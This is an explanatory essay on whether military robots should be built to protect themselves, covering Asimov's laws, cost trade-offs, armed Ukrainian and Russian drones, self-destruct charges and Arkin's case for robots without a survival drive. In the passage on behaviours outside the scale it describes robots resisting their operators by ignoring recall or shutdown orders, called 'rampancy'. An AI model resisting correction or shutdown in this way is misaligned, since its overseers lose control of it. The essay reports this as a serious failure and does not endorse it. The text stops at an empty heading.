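# Should military robots be designed to protect themselves?

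## What does it mean for a military robot to protect itself?

A military robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, works out a response and acts on it, with at least some independence from the people who control it. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy's research office, counts the Predator drone as a robot because it handles some of its own navigation, but excludes a toy car that depends entirely on its remote control. Most military robots are uncrewed systems, meaning vehicles, vessels or aircraft with nobody aboard.

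These robots are appealing largely because they are expendable. By 2007, according to news reports that Lin and colleagues cite, the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, where they had neutralised 10,000 improvised bombs. Units send a robot to dispose of a bomb so that, if the bomb explodes, they lose equipment and nobody dies.

That reasoning weakens as robots become more expensive, carry weapons and secrets, and travel far from anyone who could recover them. The designer then has to decide whether a robot under attack will evade, fight back, or continue its task and accept its own destruction. Fighting back may kill a person to save a piece of equipment, while accepting destruction may give an enemy an easy win or even let them capture the robot.

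### Saving the machine and saving people

Self-preservation, in the broad sense, is any tendency of a machine to keep itself intact or running, whether or not anyone designed that tendency. A robot vacuum cleaner that stops at the top of the stairs has it. Self-defence is much narrower and means using force against a threat. People often treat arguments for self-preservation as arguments for self-defence, but a good reason to give a robot a stair sensor doesn't by itself justify giving it a gun.

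Defending people near the machine is also different from defending the machine itself. When a gun on a crewed warship shoots down an incoming missile, it protects both the ship and its sailors. On an uncrewed vessel, the same gun would protect only the vessel, though the radar, software and ammunition may be identical. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons of this kind, lists the defence of platforms with personnel aboard separately from the defence of uncrewed ones.

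Defending a robot often also protects soldiers. An uncrewed truck may drive in a convoy with soldiers, or a robot may carry the sensors that warn a platoon of an ambush. If such a robot shoots at an attacker, the soldiers' lives may well justify the shot, but the shot then counts as defending soldiers rather than as self-protection. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether anyone would be hurt if the robot were destroyed.

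### From dodging to shooting

Protective behaviours run from harmless to lethal, roughly in this order:

1. Armour and evasion: a drone banks away when its sensors pick up a missile launch.
2. Retreat: an uncrewed boat turns for home when an unknown craft closes on it.
3. Jamming and decoys: an aircraft releases flares to draw off a heat-seeking missile.
4. Warnings: a patrol robot sounds a siren and plays a recorded order to keep back.
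5. Force against incoming munitions: a robotic vehicle shoots down an anti-tank rocket in flight.
6. Force against crewed equipment: an uncrewed aircraft fires on the fighter jet that is chasing it.
7. Force against people: a sentry robot shoots a person who is trying to disable it.

The list is ordered only roughly by danger to people. A jammer that blocks satellite navigation can endanger an airliner, while a warning siren endangers nobody. Warnings are still higher in the list because they are directed at people and imply that force may follow.

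The big step is from shooting at munitions to shooting at crewed equipment. A rocket in flight carries no one, though debris from intercepting it could still hit people, whereas a patrol boat has a crew. Military documents blur this distinction with the term "materiel target", which means that the intended object of an attack is equipment rather than people. On a plain reading, a crewed boat can be a materiel target, even though sinking it could kill the crew. A machine also can't always tell munitions from crewed equipment, since a speedboat packed with explosives may have a pilot or may itself be a robot.

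Two further behaviours don't fit on this scale. One is self-destruction to avoid capture, as when a drone downed in enemy territory wipes its memory and sets off a charge. This is close to the opposite of self-preservation, because the drone destroys itself to protect its owner's secrets. The explosion can still kill people, since those nearest to a downed drone have often come to look at it.

The other is resistance to the robot's own operators. A drone might ignore a recall order or keep its engine running after a command to shut down. The behaviours listed above counter outside threats, but this one works against the people who are supposed to be in charge, so even a mild instance is a serious failure. Lin and colleagues discuss an extreme version called "rampancy", in which a robot overwrites its programming and replaces its mission with new goals. The Department of Defense requires that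 its people be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. However, a robot that rejects a shutdown command from a hacker or a captor is doing what its designers want, so the design depends on the robot's ability to tell who is giving the order.

### How much a human controls

The usual vocabulary for human control comes from the American directive. Under remote operation, a person elsewhere actively controls the platform. A semi-autonomous weapon may track a target or time its own shot, but it engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

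An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that selects targets and fires while a human watches and can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. In ordinary speech, a weapon is fully autonomous when nobody is supervising it. A supervised weapon can become fully autonomous in practice without any change to its software. If an incoming missile will hit in four seconds and the operator needs five to understand the screen, the operator can't intervene in time, despite being authorized to.

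How independently a military robot acts depends as much on its orders as on its engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American arms company Anduril. It can carry out a full mission cycle on its own, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The official wording may change, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

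How well a weapon protects itself has little to do with how autonomous it is. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that hunts radar transmitters, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, as Just Security notes, yet it attacks by crashing into its target. A remotely driven robot, on the other hand, can be very good at avoiding damage. Since the 1960s engineers have known how to build "guarded motion", in which a human drives but onboard software blocks any move that would hit an obstacle or break a speed limit, unless the driver explicitly overrides it.

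Lethal self-defence without a human decision requires both properties, and researchers anticipated that combination early. In *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, a paper from a US Army-funded project, Arkin and Moshkina distinguished robots that extend a soldier's reach from those that make their own decisions about lethal force. They wrote that the second kind might use such force to support a mission or for its "own self-preservation". They took no position on whether it should, and Ronald Arkin is better known for arguing that a robot with no survival drive could behave better than a frightened soldier.

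### The rules on using force

If a small boat heads towards an uncrewed patrol vessel, what the vessel or its operator may do depends first on the rules of engagement, a military's orders on when, where and how its units may use force. These orders can be stricter than the law, and they change from one operation to the next. They can't cover every situation. As Lin and colleagues point out, soldiers fill the gaps with their own judgement, and whether to put a machine in that position is a policy decision.

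If people in a boat open fire on a military robot, they have committed a hostile act, which is an attack or other use of force already under way. Sensors can often detect this. Hostile intent is a threat of imminent force, which an observer infers from behaviour before any attack. For example, the boat might speed up, its crew might not answer the radio, and someone might uncover an object on the deck. The object could be a gun or a fishing net, and mistaking a net for a gun could get fishermen killed.

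Distinction is the legal duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Fishermen who accidentally come too close are none of these. A civilian who boards the vessel to steal its camera is a harder case, because stealing from an army does not obviously count as taking a direct part in hostilities.

Proportionality limits harm relative to what the force gains or averts, but the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The rule for attacks in war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Deaths among enemy fighters do not count. The rule for self-defence limits the defender to a response in keeping with the threat, and the attacker's life counts. Killing an enemy soldier to save a cheap drone could therefore pass the first test easily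 and look very bad under the second.

### Where the Third Law came from

The best-known answer to the design question comes from Asimov's (1942) short story *Runaround*, in which robots must follow three laws. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must also protect its own existence, as long as this conflicts with neither of the first two laws. Self-protection is therefore a duty, but it ranks below human safety and obedience.

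The plot depends on a change to that scheme. Two engineers send a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so its makers have strengthened the Third Law in this model. The order to fetch the selenium was casual. A gas near the selenium pool corrodes iron. As Speedy approaches, the danger grows and the Third Law pushes it back harder, until at a certain distance the push cancels the pull of the order. Speedy circles the pool at that distance for hours.

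The laws are written as a strict ranking in which obedience always beats survival, but inside the robot they work as competing weights, and a heavy enough weight on survival can cancel a weak order. The engineers try to drive Speedy off by releasing more of the gas. This only moves the point of balance, and the robot drifts back when the gas clears. One of the men finally breaks the deadlock by walking out into deadly heat, because under the First Law a threat to a human life overrides everything else. Nobody in the story uses violence, yet two people nearly die because a costly robot stays out of danger, as its makers intended.

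It is fiction and so isn't evidence, but it holds up well as design analysis because many real control systems also weigh goals against each other. A designer who gives more weight to the machine's survival also changes how it carries out its orders, even if unintentionally.

Asimov's ranking cannot be used unchanged in a weapon, however, because an armed robot breaks the First Law when it does its job. Lin and colleagues call the laws "simply inapplicable to the military context", since commanders are likely to ask such robots to use lethal force on people. Dropping the First Law's clause about inaction, as Asimov considered doing, doesn't solve the problem. Lin and colleagues describe how a robot could then start an automatic firing sequence and have no obligation to stop when a noncombatant wanders into the line of fire.

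If the designer removes the First Law and keeps the rest, obedience comes first and survival second. The robot must then protect itself whenever its orders don't cover the situation, using its gun if necessary. Removing the First Law also removes the override that freed Speedy. If the designer instead narrows the First Law so that the robot may harm only lawful targets, someone must decide whether a person who attacks an unmanned machine is a lawful target, which the ranking was supposed to settle.

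Small changes in the order of Asimov's laws have large effects. Roger Clarke's extended version, which Lin and colleagues reproduce, ranks a robot's programmed duties below its own survival, so a sentry robot would have to abandon its post under fire unless a human had directly ordered it to stay.

In 2009 the roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods, a specialist in how people work with machines, proposed a replacement for Asimov's three laws of robotics. Under their first law, nobody may deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machine meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Their second requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles, so it might ignore a hacker. Their third keeps self-protection but changes the condition on it. A robot should have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as doing so allows a smooth transfer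 of control to other agents, typically a human operator, and doesn't conflict with the other two laws.

Murphy and Woods thought that existing robots protected themselves too little. Military and bomb-squad machines left everything to a remote operator, who might be tired or overloaded and who saw the scene through a poor, delayed interface. They compared this to making an astronaut ask mission control for permission to duck. But they also knew from decades of research on autopilots that accidents happen when automation abruptly hands control to a person who has lost track of events, which is why they included the condition about transferring control. That condition still allows the machine to overrule a human in some cases. When there is very little time to react, they accepted that software might rightly block a pilot's command in order to keep an aircraft within safe limits.

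*Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) objects that both sets of laws assume a robot can make moral decisions, when such decisions rest on the interdependence of human and machine. This objection applies fully to Asimov's laws but is less fair to Murphy and Woods, who put responsibility on the people who build and deploy the robot and made interdependence central to their proposal.

Their law has a different gap, at least for weapons. It covers who has control during an emergency but barely addresses how much harm the machine may do in the meantime. That is enough for a robot that ducks, brakes or drives home after losing its radio link. But if the robot might shoot, the limit has to come from the "legal and professional standards" in their first law, and those standards are disputed when it comes to defending a machine with no one aboard.

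## Why would a military want its robots to protect themselves?

A commander who sends a robot in place of a soldier accepts that it may not come back, but still has good reasons to want it back. Officers and engineers mostly cite the price of a replacement, the mission, the secrets on board, the troops who rely on the robot, and the need to deter opponents who see an uncrewed craft as a low-risk target. Most of these reasons support giving the robot a faster engine or an erasable memory more than they support giving it a gun.

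### What a lost robot costs

In 2008, Lin and colleagues made an economic case for self-defence, questioning how practical it is to leave military robots defenceless when they cost from $100,000 to millions of dollars. They asked whether a robot threatened with destruction by an American civilian shouldn't be able to protect "our very expensive taxpayer-funded investment". They didn't answer outright. They conceded that a tendency to hold fire is a major safeguard against killing noncombatants by mistake, and that designers may have to trade off protecting the robot against protecting noncombatants. The economic case also doesn't settle whether anyone may kill to save equipment.

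Some machines cost far more than that. One unconfirmed estimate puts the price of a Global Hawk, a jet-powered American surveillance drone, at about $176 million. Scarcity also matters, because even a military with enough money can't replace an aircraft immediately. A Predator cost only $3.7 million, according to PBS NewsHour's *Unmanned U.S. Plane Shot Down Over Iraq* (2002), but CBS News' *Iraqi Jet, U.S. Spy-Plane Dogfight* reported that the US Air Force had only about 20 of them that winter and wanted them to hunt for Scud missiles if war came.

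On cost alone, a designer should fit any protection that costs less than the losses it prevents. The same test applies to armour, decoys and weapons, but weapons also take up room. A Predator could carry only one or two missiles, according to a correspondent in CNN's *Predator Drone Destroyed Iraqi Communications Van* (2002), so a missile for shooting at fighter aircraft took the place of one for the drone's mission.

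### The mission and the people who need it done

A supply robot destroyed on the way can't deliver its cargo, and Ukraine now moves many of its supplies by robot. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska says robots perform 80 per cent of front-line logistics tasks, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* puts the share at 70 per cent for one brigade. Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that ground robots had carried out more than 50,000 supply and evacuation missions that year, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*.

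When a Russian drone blows up a supply robot, soldiers in a trench may go without ammunition, so protecting the robot partly protects them. But the robot doesn't necessarily need a gun, because a second robot can make the delivery by a different track. The case for shooting is much stronger when the robot is carrying a wounded soldier, because sending another robot can't make up for losing that soldier, though the gun is then protecting the passenger rather than the robot.

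Firing back doesn't always stop the threat either. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* quotes a Wall Street Journal account of an assault north of Kharkiv in which small explosive drones, flown by pilots watching through a camera, dived at Ukrainian ground robots. One nearly destroyed a robot, which "fired back at the Russian line" with its machine gun. That may have helped the assault, but it probably did little to stop the next drone, because the pilot of such a drone usually sits well behind the line.

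### Secrets and capture

A robot can be much easier to capture whole than a crewed vehicle. Tanks and aircraft usually suffer heavy damage before capture, as Lin and colleagues point out, whereas an enemy can trap a robot and carry it off intact. Stamper, a US Navy lawyer, notes in *Life, Liberty, and Property?* (2021) that seizure can hurt the owner more than destruction because the captor can exploit sensitive systems.

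Both sides in Ukraine do this. Russian sources claimed to have recovered an intact Ukrainian Magura V5 drone boat in November 2023, according to The War Zone's *Two Russian Su-30 Flankers Downed By AIM-9s Fired From Drone Boats* (2025). Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (2025) published a breakdown of the parts in a Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone, including a Chinese modem and a Raspberry Pi hobby computer.

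A gun is a poor way to prevent a robot's capture. People who have stranded the robot can wait out of range until its battery dies, then take the gun too. *Russian Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drones Now Carrying MANPADS Missiles* (Newdick, 2026) describes a Geran drone that came down intact in northern Ukraine with an unfired anti-aircraft missile still on its back. Encryption and self-erasing memory are more useful, and so is keeping sensitive technology off the robot. When the United States lost a Predator drone over Iraq in 2001, a military spokesman said there was no plan to recover it because leaving it there would compromise no sensitive technology (PBS NewsHour, 2001).

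### The cheap target

Stamper calls uncrewed craft particularly attractive targets for a state that wants a low-risk way to check a rival. Nobody dies when one goes down, so the attacker expects no armed reply. Stamper quotes another writer's phrase that drones "have no mothers". A drone that can shoot back makes an attack riskier by endangering the attacker's own crew.

Of the reasons for self-protection, deterrence comes closest to requiring a weapon, but the weapon doesn't have to be on the robot under attack. Four days after Iraqi jets shot down a Predator in December 2002, another Predator destroyed a van that controlled an Iraqi anti-aircraft missile system, according to CNN. A military that retaliates can deter attacks on unarmed robots, although retaliation has its own dangers in a crisis.

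An onboard missile creates uncertainty for an opponent. CNN's correspondent observed that an Iraqi pilot couldn't tell whether the missile under a Predator's wing was a Hellfire, for targets on the ground, or a Stinger, for aircraft. In theory, a handful of armed drones could protect all the unarmed ones. That would be a strong argument for arming even cheap machines, if opponents reacted as the theory predicts.

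### Drones that carried missiles

The Predator was an early test of arming a drone to defend itself. In CBS News' *Pilotless Warriors Soar To Success*, Major Mark Lilly, a Predator pilot, said that the Air Force had been "baiting" the Iraqis by flying the drones over southern Iraq and fleeing whenever jets took off. Then it armed one with Stinger missiles, and that drone stayed instead of fleeing. CBS News reported that video of the encounter on 23 December 2002 shows an Iraqi MiG firing and the Predator firing back. The MiG's missile drew off the Stinger's heat seeker, according to Lilly, and hit the drone. *Iraqi Plane Shoots Down American Predator Unmanned Aircraft* (Rhem, 2002) reported that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, would say only that day that officials assumed Iraq had shot it down. Crews flew Predators from a trailer, so a person made the decision to fire.

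The MiG attacked and won this duel, so it is hard to see why Newdick cites it as an example of arming a drone to deter attack. The MiG's pilot may not have known about the Stinger beforehand. But about two weeks later Iraqi jets were back in the no-fly zone, and Pentagon officials thought they were hoping to shoot down another Predator.

Ukraine's sea drones have done better. In December 2024 Ukraine's military intelligence agency claimed that a missile from a Magura V5 had shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter. United24 Media's *The Sea Drone That Took Down Two Russian Fighter Jets*, from a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reports two helicopters shot down. The agency later said that a Magura-7 had shot down a Su-30 fighter near the port of Novorossiysk on 2 May 2025. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian maritime drone shoots down Russian fighter jet in historic strike* (2025) treated this claim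 with some caution, noting that it would be a first if true.

The evidence for that first jet is good because a Russian military blogger confirmed the loss and said that a civilian vessel had rescued both pilots, according to The Maritime Executive's *Drone Boat Shoots Down a Fighter Jet For the First Time* (2025). The agency's head, Kyrylo Budanov, told The War Zone that the boats had also downed a second Su-30 and killed its crew. There was no video of it, the outlet couldn't verify the claim, and the Russian channels it quoted acknowledged only one loss. Militarnyi's *Budanov* credits the strike to soldiers of a special unit called Group 13, which suggests that a person decided to fire, though it doesn't establish who or what released the missile.

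The boats were partly defending themselves. Russia relied on aircraft to hunt them, and Budanov presented the missiles as Ukraine's answer to Russian air power. But the Russian military commentator Vladislav Shurygin said that the Ukrainians had "lured it out and caught it". The Predator had also been used as bait. An uncrewed craft is very good bait because its owner doesn't risk anyone's life, and once it carries a missile, whether it is defending itself or ambushing an enemy depends on why someone sent it there.

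The wording of official rules can hide that difference. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, the policy researcher Zachary Kallenborn said that under the American directive, almost any weapon could count as "defending" a drone in enemy territory.

Russian jets kept flying, and on 6 June 2025 a Magura V7 fired at two more Su-30s, Budanov said in The War Zone's *AIM-9X Being Used By Ukraine's Drone Boats To Engage Russian Jets*. One escaped by releasing flares. He didn't know what had happened to the other because the boat had started to withdraw after firing its second missile. A separate boat with machine guns stood guard in case Russian patrol boats approached. Russian commentators were asking why anyone still sent crewed planes to strafe drone boats when small drones could do it. If Russia follows that advice, the missiles will have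 protected the boats from crewed aircraft but exposed them to small drones, which have no pilot to frighten and give off little heat for a missile to follow.

Something like this has already happened to the Geran. Russia first fitted some of these drones with the R-60, an outdated Soviet air-to-air missile, to threaten the helicopters and planes that hunt them. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine thinks that an operator watches through the drone's cameras and sends the launch command. Russia later added shoulder-fired missiles. As of January 2026, Newdick knew of no attempt to use either kind. One Geran carried its R-60 facing backwards, which is useful mainly for shooting at a pursuer. Militarnyi's *Russia Reverses R-60 Missiles on Shahed Drones to Counter Ukrainian Helicopters* reports that Ukrainian border guards shot it down with an interceptor drone.

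### Robots that hold ground

The best-known ground case is a Ukrainian robot with a heavy machine gun, the Droid TW 12.7, which held a road junction for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Aerial drones watched the approaches. When they confirmed a threat, an operator about 10 kilometres away received the signal and fired, a military spokesperson told Washington Technology. ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025), from a Ukrainian military outlet, also describes operators controlling the robot from a shelter. Both accounts come from the Ukrainian side, which has an interest in publicizing the result.

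The robot may have survived by staying out of sight rather than by outshooting its attackers, even though the spokesperson described the junction as under constant attack. *Ukraine Says Unmanned Gun Vehicle Held Front for 45 Days*, a news summary from Particle.news, says the unit reported that Russian forces never hit or even detected the machine, and that operators pulled it back every two days for about four hours to recharge, rearm and repair it. If so, concealment and maintenance protected the robot while it used its gun to defend the junction.

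Such operations have become more common. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) reports that the use of ground robots to hold and retake positions had sped up over the previous six months. It also describes an attack near Dobropillya in which operators used three aerial drones and two machine-gun robots to kill a five-man Russian squad. Humans controlled the weapons there too. Kryzhanivska told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill, because children and elderly people still live where the army fights.

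### Machines built to be lost

The alternative is to build attritable robots, which are cheap enough that a military can accept losing them. Designers then spend money on building more robots instead of protecting each one. A Ukrainian in the Reuters report called the ground robot "a hunk of iron sent to do the job". The Ukrainian army also uses the Hyena, a four-wheeled robot that carries explosives to Russian dugouts and isn't meant to return.

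In the autumn of 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with no soldiers among them, and Russian drones defeated them. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, argued that this was a minor setback because Ukraine had tens of thousands more ground robots in production and a later wave could succeed. Washington Technology puts the price of a ground robot at $10,000 to $30,000. At those prices, all 28 would cost less than a million dollars, or about a quarter of the price of one Predator drone. The operators, who take much longer to replace, weren't on the battlefield.

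The following calculation is illustrative, and it leaves out the value of a life or a secret.

Suppose the enemy destroys an unprotected craft on 10 per cent of its missions. A set of decoys costs $10,000 and cuts that to 7 per cent. Two anti-aircraft missiles cost $600,000 and cut it to 5 per cent. The missile price is based on United24 Media's figure of about $300,000 for a Sidewinder, while the loss rates and the decoy price are invented. The protection is lost with the craft, so the expected loss per mission is the loss rate multiplied by their combined price.

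| Price of the craft | No protection | Decoys | Two missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (ground robot) | $2,000 | $2,100 | $31,000 |
| $300,000 (sea drone) | $30,000 | $21,700 | $45,000 |
| $3.7 million (Predator) | $370,000 | $259,700 | $215,000 |
| $176 million (Global Hawk) | $17.6 million | $12.3 million | $8.8 million |

Protection saves money when it cuts the loss rate by a larger factor than it raises the price. Here the missiles halve the losses, so they are worth adding only to a craft that costs more than they do. Decoys become worth adding when the craft costs about $23,000, and the cheapest robot is not worth protecting.

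On these numbers, missiles aren't worth carrying just to protect a sea drone. Ukraine's sea drones carry them mainly because they can destroy a fighter worth about $50 million. Even a 1 per cent chance of doing so on each mission is worth $500,000, far more than the extra $15,000 in expected losses. Arming the Geran is harder to explain, since the munitions-identification project OSMP puts the price of a Shahed at only $20,000 to $50,000. But an old R-60 already in storage costs Russia very little, and the calculation leaves out any protection that a few armed drones might give the rest.

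Cheap machines can't do every military job. Ground robots struggle with obstacles and can't clear a building or a trench as infantry can, according to The Jerusalem Post. There is also no obvious $20,000 substitute for a Global Hawk, which flies 30-hour missions above 60,000 feet. But an owner can treat even an expensive machine as expendable late in its life. In 2003 the Air Force stripped the sensors from two older Predators and sent them on one-way flights over Baghdad to draw fire.

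### Running, hiding, decoys and warnings

The obvious way to protect a valuable robot without a weapon is to have it retreat. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukraine's hobbit-named robot fired on targets up to 1.3 km away* that the maker of Frodo, an armed Ukrainian robot, says it built the machine to hit and run. But retreat requires either speed or early warning. A Predator flew at about 100 miles per hour and could escape a MiG only if its crew turned for home as soon as the jet took off. Opponents can also force a retreat by bluffing. If a patrol vessel always leaves when a boat comes close, anyone with a boat can drive it away. And a robot holding a junction can't retreat without leaving the junction open to the enemy.

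Decoys give temporary protection against particular sensors. Flares saved one of the Su-30s in June 2025, and Russia has apparently put electric heaters on some Gerans to confuse heat-seeking missiles. Neither works against a machine gun. Decoys can also endanger people on the ground, as the flights over Baghdad showed. Iraqi gunners ignored both Predators, but one crashed into the Tigris, and Iraqis went looking for its pilots and fired into the reeds along the bank, CBS News reported. The drone had no pilots aboard, but anyone hiding or fishing in those reeds would have been in serious danger.

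Warnings are easy to give, and they give a lost fisherman the chance to leave. They don't work on a missile or a drone, and they reveal the position of a robot that depends on concealment. They also lose their effect if nothing follows them. People who live near a patrol robot will soon notice if nothing happens after the siren, and some of them will start taking parts off it. The designer can back up the warning without arming the robot by having it call a patrol, but this works only where a patrol can arrive in time.

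### Wiping, scuttling and blowing up

Erasing a robot's data addresses the fear of capture and hurts nobody, but it is hard to choose what should trigger it. An enemy can block a wipe command by jamming it, and if the robot instead erases itself whenever it loses contact, jamming can disable a working robot. Lin and colleagues raise the related problem that an enemy could exploit a kill switch, and a remote wipe command is a kind of kill switch. One alternative is to keep the encryption keys in memory that empties when the power goes off, so that a robot without power holds only encrypted data. The captor would still get the engine, the radio and any ammunition.

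Scuttling, or deliberately sinking a vessel, puts the hardware out of reach as well if the water is deep. In a harbour or off a beach, divers can bring the wreck up, but it may leak fuel or block a channel until they do. Scuttling may also endanger someone who has climbed aboard.

A self-destruct charge works on land and in shallow water, but it is the most dangerous of these measures. The risk depends largely on what sets it off. An operator with a working camera can check that nobody is close, but a robot in enemy hands has often lost its radio link. A timer will set off the charge even if someone has come near in the meantime. A tamper sensor is worse because it effectively turns the robot into a booby trap, which explodes when anyone touches it, whether that is an intelligence officer, a scrap collector or a child. If the charge fails to explode, the wreck remains dangerous until someone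 clears it.

Designers can reduce the danger by using a smaller charge. Destroying a memory chip inside a strong box takes far less explosive than the 20 kilograms that a Ukrainian mechanic described to Reuters as "very powerful". But a small charge leaves most of the hardware for the enemy, and on an armed robot it may set off the ammunition.

A self-destruct charge also endangers the owner's side. Mechanics have to work around it, and many ground robots do more than one job. Frodo first appeared in news reports carrying a wounded soldier, and later with a gun. A charge that makes sense on the armed version would sit beside the patient on the version that carries the wounded, unless someone removed it.

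## Would a robot with nothing to lose treat civilians better?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin saw an advantage in a military robot whose survival is worth very little. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot a driver who has misread a hand signal. A robot could let the car keep coming and find out what the driver wants, and if the car contained a bomb, the army would lose a machine rather than a soldier.

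Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, puts this first among six reasons why robots may one day behave better in battle than people do. Written out in steps, with the parts he leaves implicit, the argument is:

1. Soldiers sometimes shoot too early because they fear for their lives.
2. A robot doesn't need self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all".
3. A robot can therefore hold fire when it isn't sure who someone is, and its commander can sacrifice it if necessary.
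4. Holding fire in this way will save civilians whom soldiers would have killed.

Arkin was writing about future machines. He doesn't expect such a robot to be perfect, and asks only that it do better than human soldiers.

The argument applies only when the shooter is in danger, as at a checkpoint or in a house search. A pilot who bombs the wrong house from a safe height isn't acting out of fear, and a fearless robot with the same information would bomb it too. The argument also weakens when the robot is guarding people. If a car bomb could reach a barracks, waiting to fire puts the soldiers inside at risk, even if the robot is expendable. How much risk soldiers must accept for the sake of civilians is a separate dispute.

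### How the argument entered the law

Marco Sassóli, a professor of international law in Geneva, helped give the idea a wider audience. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), he wrote that people often kill to avoid being killed, whereas a robot has "no survival instinct" and can delay force until the last appropriate moment, after it is clear that the target and the attack are legitimate. He didn't specify who or what would determine their legitimacy, which is the main difficulty.

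The other lawyer, Christof Heyns, was the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings. In his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he wrote that a soldier who meets an unknown person may shoot at once out of a survival instinct, while a robot could go closer and return fire only if shot at.

Sassóli's rule would let a robot shoot first at a sleeping man once it was clear that he was an enemy soldier, while Heyns's would not. But Heyns's robot would shoot back at a farmer who fires at it because he thinks it is there to rob him. Being under fire shows that someone is hostile, but not that he is a fighter. A robot that returns fire is also defending itself, so the robot in Heyns's example isn't quite a robot with nothing to lose.

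Neither lawyer adds much evidence. For the claim about survival instinct, Sassóli cites Arkin himself and an earlier UN report. He admits his view is tentative, calling his hope a "first feeling" that came from seeing people commit many violations in wars where no robots fought. Heyns was more doubtful about the whole project. He accepted that robots wouldn't act out of panic, revenge or fear, but thought that decisions about killing may also need compassion and intuition, which robots lack.

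### What the Army's survey measured

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from the fourth Mental Health Advisory Team, a group of US Army specialists who surveyed troops in Iraq. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a report to Congress, places the team's work between 28 August and 3 October 2006. The team mainly assessed the troops' mental health and the care available to them, but for the first time it also asked about battlefield ethics.

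*Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, an Army press release (Harben, 2007), describes a sample of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone, or damaging or destroying Iraqi property. Soldiers were nearly twice as likely to report this if they had high levels of anger, had seen heavy combat or had screened positive for a mental health problem.

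*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives higher figures for the same 1,320 soldiers. In its table, 13 per cent had damaged property unnecessarily and 6 per cent had hit or kicked someone. The two accounts probably counted differently, though neither explains how. Both rely on soldiers' own admissions, so the real rates may be higher still.

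None of these figures is about shooting anyone. Even if the team had asked about shootings in the same words, it would have missed the case Arkin has in mind, because a soldier who fires at an approaching car out of fear usually believes he had to and wouldn't report the shooting as unnecessary.

The survey is also much better evidence about anger than about fear. The team measured anger directly and linked it to mistreatment. In Arkin's summary, losing a team member was also associated with more ethical violations. None of the 12 findings he quotes measures fear of death.

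The level of combat comes closest to measuring fear. Warner and colleagues scored it by asking how often soldiers had experienced 15 kinds of event, including ambushes, sniper fire, handling human remains and knowing someone who had been badly hurt or killed. But such events can leave a soldier frightened, furious or grieving, and the score can't separate the three.

Warner and colleagues also ran the fuller analysis that the 2006 report lacked, using 421 soldiers from one brigade in Iraq. Once they allowed for age, rank, mental health and other factors, only the combat score still clearly predicted mistreatment. Each extra point on a scale of 0 to 45 multiplied the odds of mistreatment by about 1.07, so ten more points would roughly double them. Spending more than 20 hours a week outside the base had no clear effect, although it presumably meant more danger. That counts slightly against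 fear as the main cause, but only 28 of the soldiers had admitted mistreating anyone. Warner and colleagues suggest that rage may explain the link with combat, since veterans describe feeling it after horrific events such as the death of a close comrade.

*Unethical Battlefield Conduct Reported by Soldiers Serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013) also found that aggression had the strongest association with unethical conduct, with a coefficient of 0.30. The coefficient was 0.14 for witnessing atrocities, 0.13 for fighting, and only 0.04 for post-traumatic stress disorder.

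All this supports another of Arkin's six reasons, that robots needn't feel anger or frustration, far better than it supports the one about self-preservation. The two are separate design choices, since a robot with no capacity for anger could still shoot at anything that threatened it.

Arkin says little else about fear. He quotes the philosopher Michael Walzer's remark that fear and hysteria are "always latent in combat", but fear of death isn't among the eleven explanations he lists for war crimes by troops, which include revenge for heavy losses, poor training, unclear orders and pressure for a high body count. He also cites Second World War interviews with 400 American soldiers, of whom 80 per cent had had the chance to fire at the enemy but only 15 per cent had done so. Historians have questioned that finding, but if it is even partly right, frightened soldiers often don't shoot at all,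 and fear may lead soldiers to spare some civilians as well as kill others.

Accounts of checkpoint shootings suggest that fear sometimes makes soldiers shoot too early. But Arkin's evidence doesn't show how often this happens or what share of civilian deaths it explains.

### Soldiers can improve too

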